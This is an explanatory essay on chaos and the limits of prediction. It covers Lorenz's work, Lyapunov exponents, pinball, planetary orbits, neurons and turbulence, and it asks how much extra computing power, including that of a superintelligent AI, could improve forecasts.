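# Chaos, the limits of prediction and the value of more computing power

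## Why a deterministic world can still be unpredictable

In science, chaos is behaviour that follows exact laws and still looks random. The weather is the standard example, and a ball bouncing down an old-fashioned pinball table is a simpler one. In both, a small error in what the forecaster knows about the present grows quickly until the forecast is worthless. How much further ahead could a computer predict if it had vastly more power than any built so far?

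The question matters for AI because some writers argue that computing power would help a machine with almost any goal, partly by improving its predictions. If extra computing power improved predictions only a little, that part of the argument would be weaker.

In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gave the classic description of perfect foresight. He imagined an intelligence that knew, at a single instant, every force in nature and the situation of everything those forces act on, and that was vast enough to analyse it all. For such an intelligence, he wrote, "nothing would be uncertain", and it would know the future as well as the past. Heninger and Johnson (2023) quote this passage in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* because they see the same idea behind the common assumption that a superintelligence could do practically anything. Superintelligence here means an AI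 far more capable than humans at nearly every cognitive task but still bound by physical law. Laplace thought the human mind would always remain infinitely far from the intelligence he described, though it had come closest in astronomy.

To predict the future exactly, Laplace's intelligence needs the exact laws, the exact starting state of the world and an unlimited capacity to calculate. If the laws are deterministic, having all three is enough. A faster computer helps only with the calculation. Real forecasters never have all three, and for a long time they assumed that roughly right inputs would give roughly right outputs, as the science writer James Gleick describes in *Chaos*. Astronomy seemed to support this assumption, since a tiny error in fixing the position of Halley's Comet in 1910 caused only a tiny error in predicting its return in 1986. In the early 1960s the American meteorologist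 Edward Lorenz showed that the assumption fails for some systems, however small the initial error.

A few terms make the failure easier to describe. The state of a system is the full set of numbers that describes it at one moment. A swinging pendulum needs two, the position of the bob and its speed. A realistic model of a breaking wave would need dozens or more likely hundreds, by the estimate of Lorenz (1993), in *The Essence of Chaos*, and a global weather model needs millions. If each number serves as a coordinate, the whole state becomes a single point in a space with as many dimensions as there are numbers. As time passes the point moves, and its path is the system's trajectory. The laws give the point's speed and direction wherever it happens to be. For a system with M variables they take the form

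dXᵢ/dt = Fᵢ(X₁, …, X_M), for i = 1, …, M,

where the left side is the rate at which the i-th variable changes and the function Fᵢ computes that rate from the current state. A forecast starts from an estimate of the present point and follows these rules forward. So long as the functions are reasonably smooth, exactly one trajectory passes through each point, and determinism here means just that: the same state always has the same future. The guarantee covers identical states. It does not extend to states that are merely close.

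### Lorenz's rerun

Lorenz, who worked at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, encountered the problem while trying to settle an argument with statisticians, some of whom held that linear formulas could forecast the weather as well as any other method. Such a formula might predict tomorrow's temperature in New York as a weighted sum of today's readings in Chicago and St. Louis. Lorenz planned to test the claim on artificial weather generated from his own equations. He needed weather that never repeated itself, and after many failures he found a system of twelve equations that produced it. His computer, a desk-sized Royal McBee, took roughly a minute to simulate a day.

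Edward Lorenz once repeated part of a computer weather simulation by typing in numbers from an earlier printout. The printout showed only three decimal places, so the new run started from rounded numbers. After about two simulated months, the new results looked nothing like the old ones. He suspected a bad vacuum tube, but the printouts showed no sudden break. The two runs agreed at first, then differed by one unit in the last decimal place, then by several. The difference kept doubling about every four days until all resemblance disappeared in the second month.

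Gleick gives the story's famous digits, 0.506127 in the computer's memory and 0.506 on the printout. Lorenz's account in *The Essence of Chaos* has no digits, but these fit it well. An error of 0.000127 grows to about 0.52, as large as the number itself, after twelve doublings, which take 48 days at four days each. Gleick's date for the discovery, the winter of 1961, looks wrong. *The Saltzman–Lorenz Exchange in 1961* (Lewis and Lakshmivarahan, 2024) places it in 1959, and Lorenz certainly described it at a conference in Tokyo in 1960, when the meteorologist Bert Bolin asked whether he had tried changing the initial conditions slightly.

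At the same conference, Jule Charney, a pioneer of computer forecasting, asked what would happen in a system with many more variables. His doubt was fair, because a rounding error in a simplified model of the atmosphere is weak evidence about the real one. Lorenz replied more fully three years later in *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow* (1963), which contains a general argument and a new example.

Lorenz considered systems whose variables stay within fixed bounds, as winds and temperatures do. Such a system must eventually come very close to a state it has already visited, because a bounded space has no room for an endless series of states that are all far apart. If small differences did not grow, the system would then stay close to its earlier path and more or less repeat itself. So if a system of this kind never settles into repetition, small differences in its state must grow. (Lorenz handled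 separately the case of a system still settling down from an unusual start, where stability is possible but tends to die out.) His example was a set of three equations for a fluid heated from below, simplified from a larger set by his colleague Barry Saltzman. The solution swung back and forth irregularly for as long as he ran the calculation.

Lorenz concluded from this result that, for the atmosphere, "prediction of the sufficiently distant future is impossible by any method" unless the forecaster knows present conditions exactly. Even a faster computer could not overcome this limit. He qualified his conclusion because the atmosphere is not obviously finite or deterministic, and nobody can be certain that it never repeats without observing it forever. His argument also didn't establish how distant "sufficiently distant" was. He wrote that it could be "a few days or a few centuries".

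### What chaos is, and what it only resembles

Sensitive dependence, in which two nearly identical starting states soon lead to very different outcomes, spoiled the rerun. A system can amplify errors without being chaotic. Lorenz compares two kinds of system in which a difference of one unit between two states grows to a hundred units. In the non-chaotic kind, a difference of a hundredth of a unit grows only to one unit, so measuring the starting state a hundred times more accurately makes the forecast a hundred times more accurate. In the chaotic kind, a difference of a hundredth or even a millionth of a unit also grows to a hundred units, though smaller differences take longer to do so.

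Pinball shows how poor a bargain this is for the person measuring. When Lorenz computed the paths of two balls that left the plunger at nearly equal speeds, he found that the angle between them could easily increase tenfold at each pin. Someone who judges a ball's direction by eye cannot predict which pin it will strike third or fourth. Electronic equipment accurate to a thousandth of a degree would extend the forecast by two or three pins. (The Lyapunov exponent, the average exponential rate at which a very small error grows, puts a number on this sort of thing.)

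Chaos is easy to confuse with randomness. In a random process, such as a coin toss, more than one thing can happen next. A chaotic process allows only one next step from any given state, but it is hard to forecast because two states that look the same lead to different places. Real objects are also subject to some randomness, since stray air currents disturb even a clock's pendulum and subatomic events appear to be truly random. Lorenz therefore asked whether a system would still behave irregularly if the true randomness could be removed. He thought that a falling leaf would, because the wind that carries it is part of the weather.

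Complexity, at least in the ordinary sense of having many interacting parts, is also different from chaos. Three equations were enough to produce chaos in 1963. Lorenz told Gleick that ocean tides are "just as complicated as the atmosphere", yet people predict them accurately months ahead because most of their motion is periodic. The weather has a periodic part too, which is why anyone can predict that next summer will be warmer than this winter, but people want weather forecasts for the part that isn't periodic.

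Chaos does not come from ignorance of the laws either. Lorenz knew the laws of his artificial weather completely because he wrote them. Both runs followed the same laws and still diverged.

### Three sources of forecast error

Ignorance of the laws does spoil forecasts, of course, and it helps to keep it apart from the other things that do.

Initial-condition error is the difference between the true starting state and the one the forecaster uses. In 1965 Lorenz pointed out that thunderstorms could go undetected between observing stations, even over populated land, and that hurricanes could go undetected over parts of the ocean. Satellites now detect the hurricanes, but no network records every gust, and every instrument has finite precision.

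Model error arises because the forecasting rules differ from the real ones. Heninger and Johnson say that a theory deserves trust only under the conditions in which people have tested it, and that every model leaves out some outside influences on the system. More computing power can reduce part of this error. Weather forecasters simplify their equations so that their computers can handle them, and a more powerful computer lets them simplify less. But computing power alone cannot supply the correct rule for a process that nobody has observed properly.

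Arithmetic error arises because a computer keeps a limited number of digits and usually advances time in small jumps, so its answer drifts away from the exact solution of the equations. Lorenz noted in 1963 that a machine with a fixed number of digits can represent only finitely many states, so its simulated weather must eventually repeat itself exactly, even where the true solution never would. He also noted that increasing the precision during the run avoids this. More digits and shorter jumps require only more computing time, so arithmetic error is the only source of error that computing alone can make as small as a given forecast requires.

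Lorenz's famous rerun is hard to place among the three types of error. The error came from rounding, as an arithmetic error does, but it acted as an initial-condition error because Lorenz used the rounded number as a starting state. He could have removed it by typing in all the digits, because the computer had held the exact state of the simulated weather. Forecasters can't do this for the real atmosphere, because nobody knows its exact state.

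In 1951, more than twenty years before chaos got its modern name, the British meteorologist Eric Eady argued that observations are never complete, so they are compatible with a whole set of possible futures, which spread apart over time. Lorenz (2005) quotes him at length in *A look at some details of the growth of initial uncertainties*. A direct computation, Eady wrote, will "simply pick out, arbitrarily, one member of the set". A faster computer can do this sooner, and it can also compute many members to map how widely they spread, which is useful to know. But the calculation cannot show which member is the real future, because all of them fit the data equally well.

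### Practical and intrinsic limits

The predictability horizon is the lead time after which a forecast is no better than a guess from past statistics, such as the average rainfall for the time of year. The practical limit is the horizon that forecasters reach with today's measurements and models, and it changes as either improves. The intrinsic limit is the horizon that would remain with near-perfect measurements and a near-perfect model. Lorenz related the two limits in a 1982 remark, reproduced by Encyclopedia.pub, that the skill of current forecasts sets a lower bound on how predictable the weather is and the instability of the atmosphere sets an upper bound. Better instruments and bigger computers can improve forecasts only within the range between these bounds.

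Gleick illustrates the limit of prediction with a thought experiment in which sensors one foot apart cover the Earth and rise at one-foot intervals to the top of the atmosphere. Every reading is perfect, and the data go to an infinitely powerful computer. The computer still could not predict whether Princeton, New Jersey, would have sun or rain on a day one month away, because the sensors would miss small fluctuations in the air between them. The resulting errors would spread from one foot to ten feet and eventually to the size of the globe.

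If that is right, even unlimited computing power and better instruments than anyone will ever build could not extend daily weather forecasts to a month. But sensitive dependence alone does not imply such a fixed limit. In Lorenz's 1963 equations, as Physics Today's *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* points out, a forecaster can see as far ahead as desired by making the initial error small enough. Each extension requires a further reduction in the error, which soon becomes impractical, but there is no point beyond which forecasts cannot be extended. A fixed limit requires errors in the smallest features to grow so much faster than errors in the large ones that reducing them further adds almost no time to the forecast. Lorenz argued in 1969 that the atmosphere behaves this way and put its limit at about two weeks. Most meteorologists came to accept the figure, though *Disillusionment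 and rebirth of deterministic weather forecasting and climate prediction* (Mu, Duan and Qin, 2025) stresses that nobody had strictly proved it.

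## Lyapunov exponents and the length of a forecast

The difference between Lorenz's two runs doubled about every four days. A forecaster who knows such a rate can work out the length of the forecast with a little algebra.

Imagine two copies of a system whose states start a tiny distance δ₀ apart. In a chaotic system the distance grows, on average, as

δ(t) ≈ δ₀ e^(λt),

and the constant λ is the Lyapunov exponent, after the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov. An error takes a time 1/λ, the Lyapunov time, to grow by a factor of e (about 2.72). It takes ln 2/λ, or roughly 0.69/λ, to double. A doubling time of four days therefore means an exponent of about 0.17 per day. If λ is positive and the system stays within fixed bounds, the system is chaotic. If λ is zero, errors may still grow, but more slowly than exponentially. If it is negative, they die away.

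A system has as many Lyapunov exponents as it has variables. Cecconi, Falcioni and Vulpiani, in *Complexity Characterization of Dynamical Systems Through Predictability*, describe a tiny ball of possible starting states that stretches in some directions and shrinks in others, becoming an ellipsoid. Each axis of the ellipsoid has its own exponent. Almost any error lies at least partly along the axis that stretches fastest, and that part soon becomes much larger than the rest, so "the" Lyapunov exponent usually means the largest one.

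### How much time better measurement buys

Suppose a forecast starts with an error δ and becomes useless when the error reaches Δ. It lasts for the time T at which δe^(λT) = Δ. Taking logarithms gives the horizon:

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ).

Cutting the initial error to a tenth raises the logarithm by ln 10, about 2.30, so the forecast lasts 2.30/λ longer. The gain is the same however accurate the original measurements were. If errors grew only in proportion to elapsed time, the same improvement would make the forecast last ten times as long.

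If errors double every 1.5 days, the Lyapunov exponent is 0.69/1.5, or 0.46 per day, and each tenfold cut in the initial error adds 2.30/0.46, or about 5.0 days, to the forecast. An initial error one-thousandth the size of the tolerable error allows a 15-day forecast. Extending the forecast to 30 days requires measurements a thousand times better, and reaching 45 days requires another factor of a thousand. Heninger and Johnson call these logarithmic returns.

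The formula assumes perfect rules and flawless arithmetic, so computing power does not appear in it. A bigger computer can lengthen such a forecast only by lowering δ, for instance by estimating the present state more accurately from the same observations. Halving λ would double the horizon, but λ is a property of the system that a forecaster cannot change.

### Pinball at atomic precision

*You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) works through a case simple enough to calculate by hand. Three discs sit at the corners of an equilateral triangle near the top of a table. Each disc has a radius R of 2 cm, and the gap L between each pair is 5 cm. The table is flat and frictionless, and the ball loses no speed when it bounces.

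A ball whose path would miss the centre of a disc by a distance b strikes the disc at an angle θ from head-on, where b = R sin θ. Shift the path sideways by a small amount db, and the angle changes by dθ = db/(R cos θ). The ball leaves a disc at the same angle at which it arrives, so the directions of the old and new outgoing paths differ by 2dθ. By the time the ball has crossed the gap, the paths are at least 2L dθ apart. Since cos θ is never more than 1,

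new separation ≥ (2L/R) db = 5 db.

Each bounce multiplies the error by at least five, so twelve bounces multiply it by at least 244 million. An error of 10⁻¹⁰ m, roughly the width of an atom, grows to at least 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disc, so if one ball hits the next disc in the middle, the other misses it.

In the horizon formula, λ is ln 5, or 1.61 per bounce, so a tenfold gain in precision extends the forecast by 1.4 bounces. A launcher accurate to a tenth of a millimetre would allow a forecast of about three bounces. Making it a million times more accurate, down to the width of an atom, would add fewer than nine. Heninger's figure leaves out errors in the ball's velocity, so these forecast lengths are overestimates.

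Heninger treats an atom's width as a limit in principle and cites Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, under which a sharper position means a less certain velocity. But the uncertainty in velocity shrinks as mass grows. For a real pinball, which weighs about 80 grams, the principle alone would allow someone to locate the ball's centre at least ten million times more finely than an atom's width. This correction hardly matters, because ten million times more precision would extend the forecast by only ten bounces, and the jitter of the atoms in the ball and the discs would limit the precision long before the uncertainty principle did.

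A full quantum calculation would not help either. Heninger argues that the ball's wave function, which gives the probability of finding it in each place, would spread at the same rate as the ordinary error and eventually cover the whole table. The arithmetic of prediction is therefore sound, although critics dispute what it implies about a player's skill.

### From planets to neurons

The same formula applies to systems that change at very different speeds. Laplace thought astronomy came closest to perfect foresight, and over human lifetimes it does. Over longer periods, the planets' motion is chaotic too. The French astronomer Jacques Laskar showed this in 1989 by averaging out the planets' trips around the Sun and computing only the slow deformation of their orbits. His equations had 153,824 terms, but they could be solved in steps of 500 years, while a direct calculation needed steps of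 half a day. A computer could therefore cover 200 million years in a few hours.

The inner solar system, from Mercury to Mars, has an estimated Lyapunov time of about 5 million years. Laskar (2012) explains in *Is the Solar System stable?* that an error of 15 metres in the Earth's starting position grows to about 150 metres after 10 million years and to 150 million kilometres, the distance from the Earth to the Sun, after 100 million years. Zeebe and Kocken (2024), in *Applying Astronomical Solutions and Milanković Forcing in the Earth Sciences*, start from an error of one centimetre, which grows to that distance after 90 to 150 million years, depending on whether the Lyapunov time is nearer 3 or 5 million years.

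Geologists, who use past orbits to date rocks, run into trouble sooner. Zeebe and Kocken compare three reconstructions of the Earth's orbit that start from identical positions but differ slightly in the number of asteroids included and the assumed flattening of the Sun. Even the largest asteroids have about a ten-billionth of the Sun's mass. The reconstructions match closely back to about 58 million years ago and then quickly diverge. The divergence starts with model error, which chaos amplifies just as it amplifies an error in the starting position.

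Larger omissions can mislead in other ways. In 2024 Kaib and Raymond concluded that passing stars had disturbed the Earth's orbit enough to affect reconstructions of ancient climate. *No influence of passing stars on paleoclimate reconstructions* (2025) found no such effect over the past 56 million years, and traced the disagreement to the earlier study's simplified model, which left out the Moon and the Sun's flattening.

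Neurons are at the other extreme. *Chaos in Humans* (2023), a survey by the research group AI Impacts, gives Lyapunov times in seconds per bit. This is the time an error takes to double, since the forecaster loses one binary digit of accuracy with each doubling. It is 5 to 10 milliseconds for a small network of guinea pig neurons and 0.3 to 0.5 seconds for electrical recordings of the brain during an epileptic seizure. Researchers dispute whether recordings of normal brain activity show chaos at all, because some kinds of noise look much like chaos.

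| System | Time for a small error to double | Time gained from a tenfold more accurate start |
|---|---|---|
| Inner planets | about 3.5 million years | about 11.5 million years |
| Lorenz's twelve-equation weather | about 4 days | about 13 days |
| Weather, illustrative figure | 1.5 days | 5.0 days |
| Brain during an epileptic seizure | 0.3–0.5 seconds | 1.0–1.7 seconds |
| Small network of guinea pig neurons | 5–10 milliseconds | 17–33 milliseconds |

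AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) puts the Lyapunov time of neuron-based chaos at typically less than a second. It concludes that even the most accurate copy of a brain that physics allows would stop matching the original within a second. That conclusion treats the Lyapunov time as the forecast horizon, which also depends on the size of the initial error. If errors doubled every 0.4 seconds, a copy whose initial error was a millionth of the tolerable one would stay close to the original for about 8 seconds. That is still very short, so the broader point holds wherever a brain really is chaotic.

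### The demand for measurement

A growing error can also be described as a loss of information. Boffetta, Cencini and colleagues illustrate this in *Predictability* with a simple rule that doubles a number between 0 and 1, drops any whole part, and repeats. In binary, doubling moves every digit one place to the left, and dropping the whole part deletes the digit that has crossed the point, so each step removes one digit of the starting number. Getting ten correct binary digits after a hundred steps therefore requires knowing 110 digits at the start. For almost every starting number, those digits are as irregular as a series of coin tosses, so no shorter description could supply them.

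Their second illustration involves a friend on Mars who wants to follow a chaotic system to within a tolerance Δ. The sender transmits the rule once, then the current state with an error δ. The friend's computer runs the rule until the error has grown to Δ, which takes (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ) on average. The sender then transmits a correction, and bringing the error back down to δ takes log₂(Δ/δ) bits. Dividing the bits by the time gives

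bits per unit of time = λ/ln 2.

Both δ and Δ cancel out, so the average rate is the same whether the sender transmits long corrections rarely or short ones often. This is the entropy rate, the number of bits per unit of time needed to keep track of a chaotic system. With a doubling time of 1.5 days, it is two-thirds of a bit per day for a single direction of error growth.

Most systems stretch errors in several directions at once, and each direction needs its own supply of bits. Pesin's formula adds them up:

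h = sum of all the positive λᵢ,

where h is the entropy rate, again divided by ln 2 to convert it to bits. Directions in which errors shrink add nothing, because those errors soon become too small for the instruments to detect. (The equality holds in typical cases. In general the sum is only an upper limit on h.) A system with very many stretching directions can therefore demand a great deal of measurement even if no single exponent is large.

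*Predictability in the large* describes the entropy rate as the bandwidth an observer needs to reproduce a system faithfully later. If the observer is sending data to a friend on Mars who already has the system's rule and can run it perfectly, giving the friend a faster computer would not reduce that bandwidth, because the missing bits have to come from someone observing the system.

### Where the formula fails

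Cecconi and colleagues call the horizon formula "too naive to be of practical relevance" for realistic systems. One reason is that the Lyapunov exponent describes only extremely small errors, and larger ones can behave quite differently.

They show this with a model in which a chaotic variable slightly disturbs a regular, rotating one. The strength of the disturbance is 1/100,000, and the chaotic variable starts with an error of 10⁻¹⁰ that doubles at each step. Applied to the whole system, the formula suggests that the error will reach 0.01 in only about 27 steps. That is correct for the chaotic variable, but its error soon reaches its maximum, and from then on it only disturbs the regular variable at random. The error in the regular variable then grows with the square root of time and takes on the order of a million steps to reach 0.01. An asteroid and two planets behave in much the same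 way. The asteroid's path may be chaotic and its gravity affects the planets, but forecasters can predict the planets' paths for a very long time without tracking the asteroid closely.

Molecules in a fluid collide so often that the Lyapunov exponent for their motion is about 10¹¹ per second, yet the fluid as a whole can flow regularly. Coarse-graining, or describing a system only by its larger or slower features, can therefore remove most of the chaos. The atmosphere also has a large exponent because of small-scale convection, but Cecconi and colleagues note that forecasts of large-scale weather work for about 10 days.

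The finite-size Lyapunov exponent, which measures how fast an error of a given size grows, is more useful for such systems. It may be far lower for large errors than for small ones, so a forecast that starts with a large error can remain useful for longer than the growth rate of small errors would suggest. In turbulence, however, the smallest errors grow so fast that reducing them further extends the forecast very little.

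The exponent is also an average over states that may differ greatly in predictability. Boffetta and colleagues measured how long forecasts lasted in Lorenz's three-equation model of 1963. At the usual setting, the average was 10.8 of the model's time units, with a standard deviation of 1.8. With much stronger heating, the average fell to 8.2, but the standard deviation rose to 4.4 because a few forecasts lasted far longer than the rest. A single horizon would therefore be a fair summary only at the usual setting.

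Zeebe and Kocken report similar unevenness among the planets. In one set of simulations, tiny shifts in the Earth's starting position, on the order of 15 centimetres, made the orbit diverge at widely different times. The size of the shift had no consistent relation to the time of divergence. One pair of runs agreed for about 100 million years. A careful check showed that this was a valid solution, although a statistician might have been tempted to discard it as an outlier.

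Finally, no error can grow forever in a system that stays within bounds. The Earth's orbital eccentricity, a measure of how far the orbit departs from a circle, varies only between about 0 and 0.06, so two reconstructions of it cannot differ by more than 0.06. Zeebe and Kocken plot the difference between two such reconstructions. It grows roughly in proportion to time for the first 40 million years, because small calculation errors dominate. Exponential growth, the only stage the horizon formula describes, then takes over until the difference reaches its limit after about 60 million years.

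### What remains predictable

Once the error has reached its ceiling, the forecast of the state is worthless, but the probabilities of different states may still be known very well. Suppose a number follows the doubling rule, and its starting value is known only to lie in an interval one-thousandth wide. After ten doublings, that interval has stretched across the whole range from 0 to 1, so the number could be almost anywhere. The same stretching brings the chance that the number lies in the lower half very close to one-half, and the chance stays there however many more steps follow.

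Weather and climate differ in this way. Nobody can say whether it will rain in Paris on a particular day next year, but the historical record gives a good estimate of how likely it is. According to Heninger and Johnson, people can reliably predict the statistics of relatively simple chaotic systems, and a superintelligence might predict them better. It could also generate realistic examples of how such a system behaves, without knowing which will happen.

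For the planets, computing power has been most useful for simulating many possible futures. In 2008 Laskar and his colleague Mickaël Gastineau used a new French supercomputer to simulate 2,501 futures of the solar system, each 5 billion years long and compatible with what astronomers knew about the present. The work took about six months. In 1% of the runs, Mercury's orbit became so elongated that it could collide with Venus or the Sun. In one run, the whole inner solar system became unstable after about 3.4 billion years. They then ran 201 slight variations on that future. Mars hit the Earth in 29 of them, and Venus hit it in 18.

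Zeebe (2015), in *Highly stable evolution of Earth's future orbit*, ran 1,600 simulations over the same period. The Earth's orbit stayed stable in all of them, and a large change in Mercury's orbit was less likely than in earlier estimates. The two sets of results do not conflict over the Earth, since something that happens once in 2,501 runs could easily be absent from 1,600. No computer can predict where the Earth will be in its orbit 5 billion years from now, which is fifty times the horizon for the planets' positions, but there is good evidence that the Earth will still be going round the Sun in much the same way.

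These probabilities are only as accurate as the model used to calculate them. Laskar found that leaving general relativity out of the model raised the probability of planetary collisions within 5 billion years from about 1% to 60%. Running more simulations without relativity would have made the 60% figure more precise without correcting it.

### When the statistics change too

Some chaotic systems, including the inner solar system, are non-stationary, meaning their statistics change over time. *Timescales of Chaos in the Inner Solar System* (Mogavero, Hoang and Laskar, 2023) describes the inner solar system as out of equilibrium because the range of orbits the planets might occupy keeps spreading. Even the Lyapunov time varies between simulated futures and does not settle to a constant value. After 5 billion years, it is most often about 4 million years, but it is as long as 10 million in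 a few runs.

Statistics that drift can still be predictable. Laskar (2008), in *Chaotic diffusion in the Solar System*, found that the probabilities of different shapes and tilts for the inner planets' orbits change in a regular way over 5 billion years, which a simple formula describes. Forecasting is harder when a system's statistics drift chaotically, because then even the probabilities can be predicted only so far ahead.

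Other systems are multistable, meaning they can settle into different kinds of behaviour depending on how they start. If the starting state is close to the boundary between two kinds, a tiny error determines which one follows. *Reduced solar quadrupole moment compensates for lack of asteroids* (2025) notes that moving Mercury's starting position by a few centimetres can determine whether a simulated solar system remains stable for 5 billion years or ejects Mercury. Simulations can still estimate how likely each outcome is, but an average of the two outcomes would not describe either one.

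AI Impacts reports both complications in nervous systems. Some small networks of neurons jump rapidly between two chaotic states with different statistics. It might therefore be possible for some purposes, but not others, to model a brain's typical behaviour without predicting any particular thought or action. AI Impacts makes no strong claim either way. Heninger and Johnson add that a few patterns can persist even when most of the statistics cannot be predicted. Their example is the energy spectrum of a fluid, which shows how much of its kinetic energy is in swirls of each size.

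## Turbulence and limits that better precision cannot remove

A turbulent fluid contains eddies of many sizes. In the air they range from weather systems a thousand kilometres across to swirls of about a millimetre, where viscosity, the fluid's internal friction, smooths out the motion. Small eddies turn over faster than large ones, so errors in small eddies grow faster.

The horizon formula overestimates how far ahead such a flow can be predicted. It assumes that errors grow at a single rate, so a forecaster who measured that rate on large weather systems would conclude that every tenfold cut in the initial error adds the same amount of time to the forecast. In turbulence each cut adds less time than the one before, because the remaining error is in faster eddies. If the gains shrink quickly enough, their total is finite, and no improvement in measurement can extend the forecast beyond that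 limit.

People usually use "butterfly effect" to mean sensitive dependence. *The real butterfly effect* (Palmer, Döring and Seregin, 2014) argues from the historical record that Lorenz meant something stronger. In his sense, error spreads from the smallest scales to the largest so quickly that the forecast has a finite time limit, however small the initial error.

### Lorenz's argument of 1969

With Lorenz's three equations of 1963, better precision can always extend the forecast. In 1969 he argued that the atmosphere is different because the future error cannot be reduced below some minimum unless the initial error is exactly zero.

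He took an equation for two-dimensional flow and derived from it equations for the average energy of the error at each scale. He sorted the motions into 21 bands, each covering eddies half the size of those in the band above, from 40,000 kilometres down to 38 metres. He also had to assume how much energy the flow itself has in each band.

Lorenz then put an error into only the smallest band. It disturbed slightly larger eddies, which disturbed still larger ones. Durran and Weyn (2016) plot this spread from 20 minutes to three days after the start. Lorenz counted a band as unpredictable once the error in it had as much energy as the flow itself. The 38-metre eddies reached that point after 2.9 minutes and the largest scale after 16.8 days.

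Going down the scales, each interval between one loss and the next seemed to be about 2^(−2/3), or 63%, of the interval above it. The longest was 9,648 minutes. A series whose terms shrink by a constant factor has a finite sum even if it never ends. Shen, Pielke and Zeng (2024), in *Revisiting Lorenz's and Lilly's Empirical Formulas for Predictability Estimates*, calculate that continuing the series below 38 metres for ever would extend the forecast of the largest scale by only 1.6 minutes. Lorenz concluded that some deterministic fluids are "observationally indistinguishable from indeterministic systems".

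### Why the times add up to a finite total

In the early 1970s Douglas Lilly, another meteorologist, found a shorter way to derive the same series. *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence* (Valadão, Aurell and colleagues, 2026) sets out his derivation, which uses the turnover time of an eddy. This is the eddy's size ℓ divided by its speed u.

In turbulence, large eddies pass energy to smaller ones until viscosity turns it into heat. The Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov proposed in 1941 that, between those extremes, an eddy's speed depends only on its size and on ε, the energy passed down per kilogram per second. The units then allow just one combination, u ∼ (εℓ)^(1/3), so the turnover time is

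τ = ℓ/u ∼ ε^(−1/3) ℓ^(2/3).

An eddy eight times as large therefore takes four times as long to turn over. Lilly supposed that an error in eddies of one size spoils the eddies twice as large after about one turnover time. If the largest eddy has turnover time τ, an error that starts in vanishingly small eddies reaches it after

T = τ (1 + 2^(−2/3) + 2^(−4/3) + …) = τ / (1 − 2^(−2/3)) ≈ 2.7 τ.

Suppose eddies 1,000 kilometres across turn over in a day. Eddies 1 kilometre across are a thousand times smaller, and 1,000^(2/3) is 100, so they turn over 100 times faster, in about 14 minutes. Errors from far smaller eddies make them unpredictable after 2.7 turnover times, or about 39 minutes. Perfect knowledge of everything at 1 kilometre and below therefore adds only about 39 minutes to a forecast of the 1,000-kilometre eddies, which become unpredictable after about 2.7 days either way.

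| Eddy size | Turnover time | Forecast time gained by knowing everything at this size and below |
|---|---|---|
| 100 km | 5.2 hours | 14 hours |
| 10 km | 67 minutes | 3.0 hours |
| 1 km | 14 minutes | 39 minutes |
| 100 m | 3.1 minutes | 8.4 minutes |
| 1 foot (30 cm) | 3.9 seconds | 11 seconds |

If sensors miss every eddy smaller than the gap between them, the same numbers imply that moving them from 100 kilometres apart to 10 extends the forecast by 11 hours. Going from 10 kilometres to 1 adds 2.4 hours, and from 1 kilometre to 100 metres adds half an hour. In a three-dimensional network, each of these steps takes a thousand times as many sensors. In Gleick's thought experiment the sensors are already a foot apart, and perfect knowledge of the air between them would add 11 seconds.

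### The energy spectrum decides

The two-thirds power depends on the flow's energy spectrum E(k), which describes how its energy is spread over eddies of different sizes. The wavenumber k is the number of waves that fit into a given distance, so small eddies have large wavenumbers. If E(k) is proportional to k^(−p), the spectrum is a straight line of slope −p on logarithmic axes. Kolmogorov's theory gives a slope of −5/3.

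Leung, Leutbecher and colleagues (2019), in *Atmospheric predictability*, give the general rule. If the time an error needs at each scale depends only on k and E(k), the units again leave one combination:

τ ∼ [k³E(k)]^(−1/2) ∼ k^(−(3−p)/2).

For a slope of −5/3 this is the two-thirds power again, so each halving of size multiplies the time by 0.63, and the sum is 2.7 times its largest term. For −7/3 the factor is 0.79, and the sum rises to 4.8 times its largest term. For −3 the factor is 1, so errors take as long to cross each band of small eddies as each band of large ones, and the sum has no limit. Each halving of the smallest known eddy then adds the same amount of time, as in the horizon formula.

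Lorenz expected unlimited predictability at a slope of −3, but he extrapolated this from shallower slopes. When Leung and colleagues ran his model at −3, the times shrank slightly with size, in proportion to size to the power 0.05. In five pairs of direct simulations of two-dimensional flow, the power was 0.24. Either power makes the sum of the times finite, though with 0.05 the sum is about 29 times its largest term. Leung and colleagues could not explain why their results disagree with Lorenz's guess. They agree with him that spectra shallower than −3 give a fixed limit in practice and steeper ones do not.

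The slope of the atmosphere's energy spectrum is close to −3 at the scale of large weather systems and close to −5/3 at smaller scales. The slope at the smallest scales determines whether a fixed limit on prediction exists, but the steeper range affects how soon forecasts reach it. In a doctoral thesis, Leung finds that the steep range slows error growth well into the smaller scales, so fast growth may appear only when global weather models begin to resolve scales of a few kilometres. The 2.7 days in the worked example is therefore an illustration, not an estimate for real weather.

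*Long range predictability of atmospheric flows* (2001) reports that in frictionless two-dimensional flow, interactions among many eddies can make the large-scale motion more predictable.

### Objections to the 1969 model

Lorenz warned that his result rested on assumptions he could not rigorously defend. According to Rotunno and Snyder's *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows* (2008), the main objection was that he combined a two-dimensional equation with a −5/3 spectrum at scales where theory and observation both support −3. Leung and colleagues cite Rotunno and Snyder's generalised model as showing that the slope of the spectrum matters much more than the type of equation. This weakens the objection to Lorenz's two-dimensional equation, but not to his choice of slope.

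*Exploring the Origin of the Two-Week Predictability Limit* (2024), also by Shen's group, points out that the model consists of 21 linear equations with no friction, so it "is not a turbulence model". The model is also ill-conditioned, meaning that small changes in its inputs can change its answers a great deal. In their paper on the formulas, Shen and colleagues checked Lorenz's own table of times. Each interval should be 63% of the one above it, but they found ratios from about 22% to 71%. They add that nobody has shown that Lorenz's intervals are proportional to Lilly's turnover times, which are a different physical quantity.

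These are good reasons to distrust the exact figure of 2.7, and even better reasons to distrust any number of days calculated from it. They cast less doubt on the total being finite, because any factor that stays clearly below 1 gives a finite sum.

Shen and colleagues also dispute the finite total, showing that it depends on how the scales are listed. The series converges if each wavenumber is double the last, but if the wavenumbers are 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, it becomes 1 + 2^(−2/3) + 3^(−2/3) + …, which grows without limit. This objection looks weaker, because the second sum counts a full turnover time for the error to spread even between wavenumbers 1,000 and 1,001, whose eddies are almost the same size. Valadão and colleagues note that Lilly's sum makes sense only for well-separated scales.

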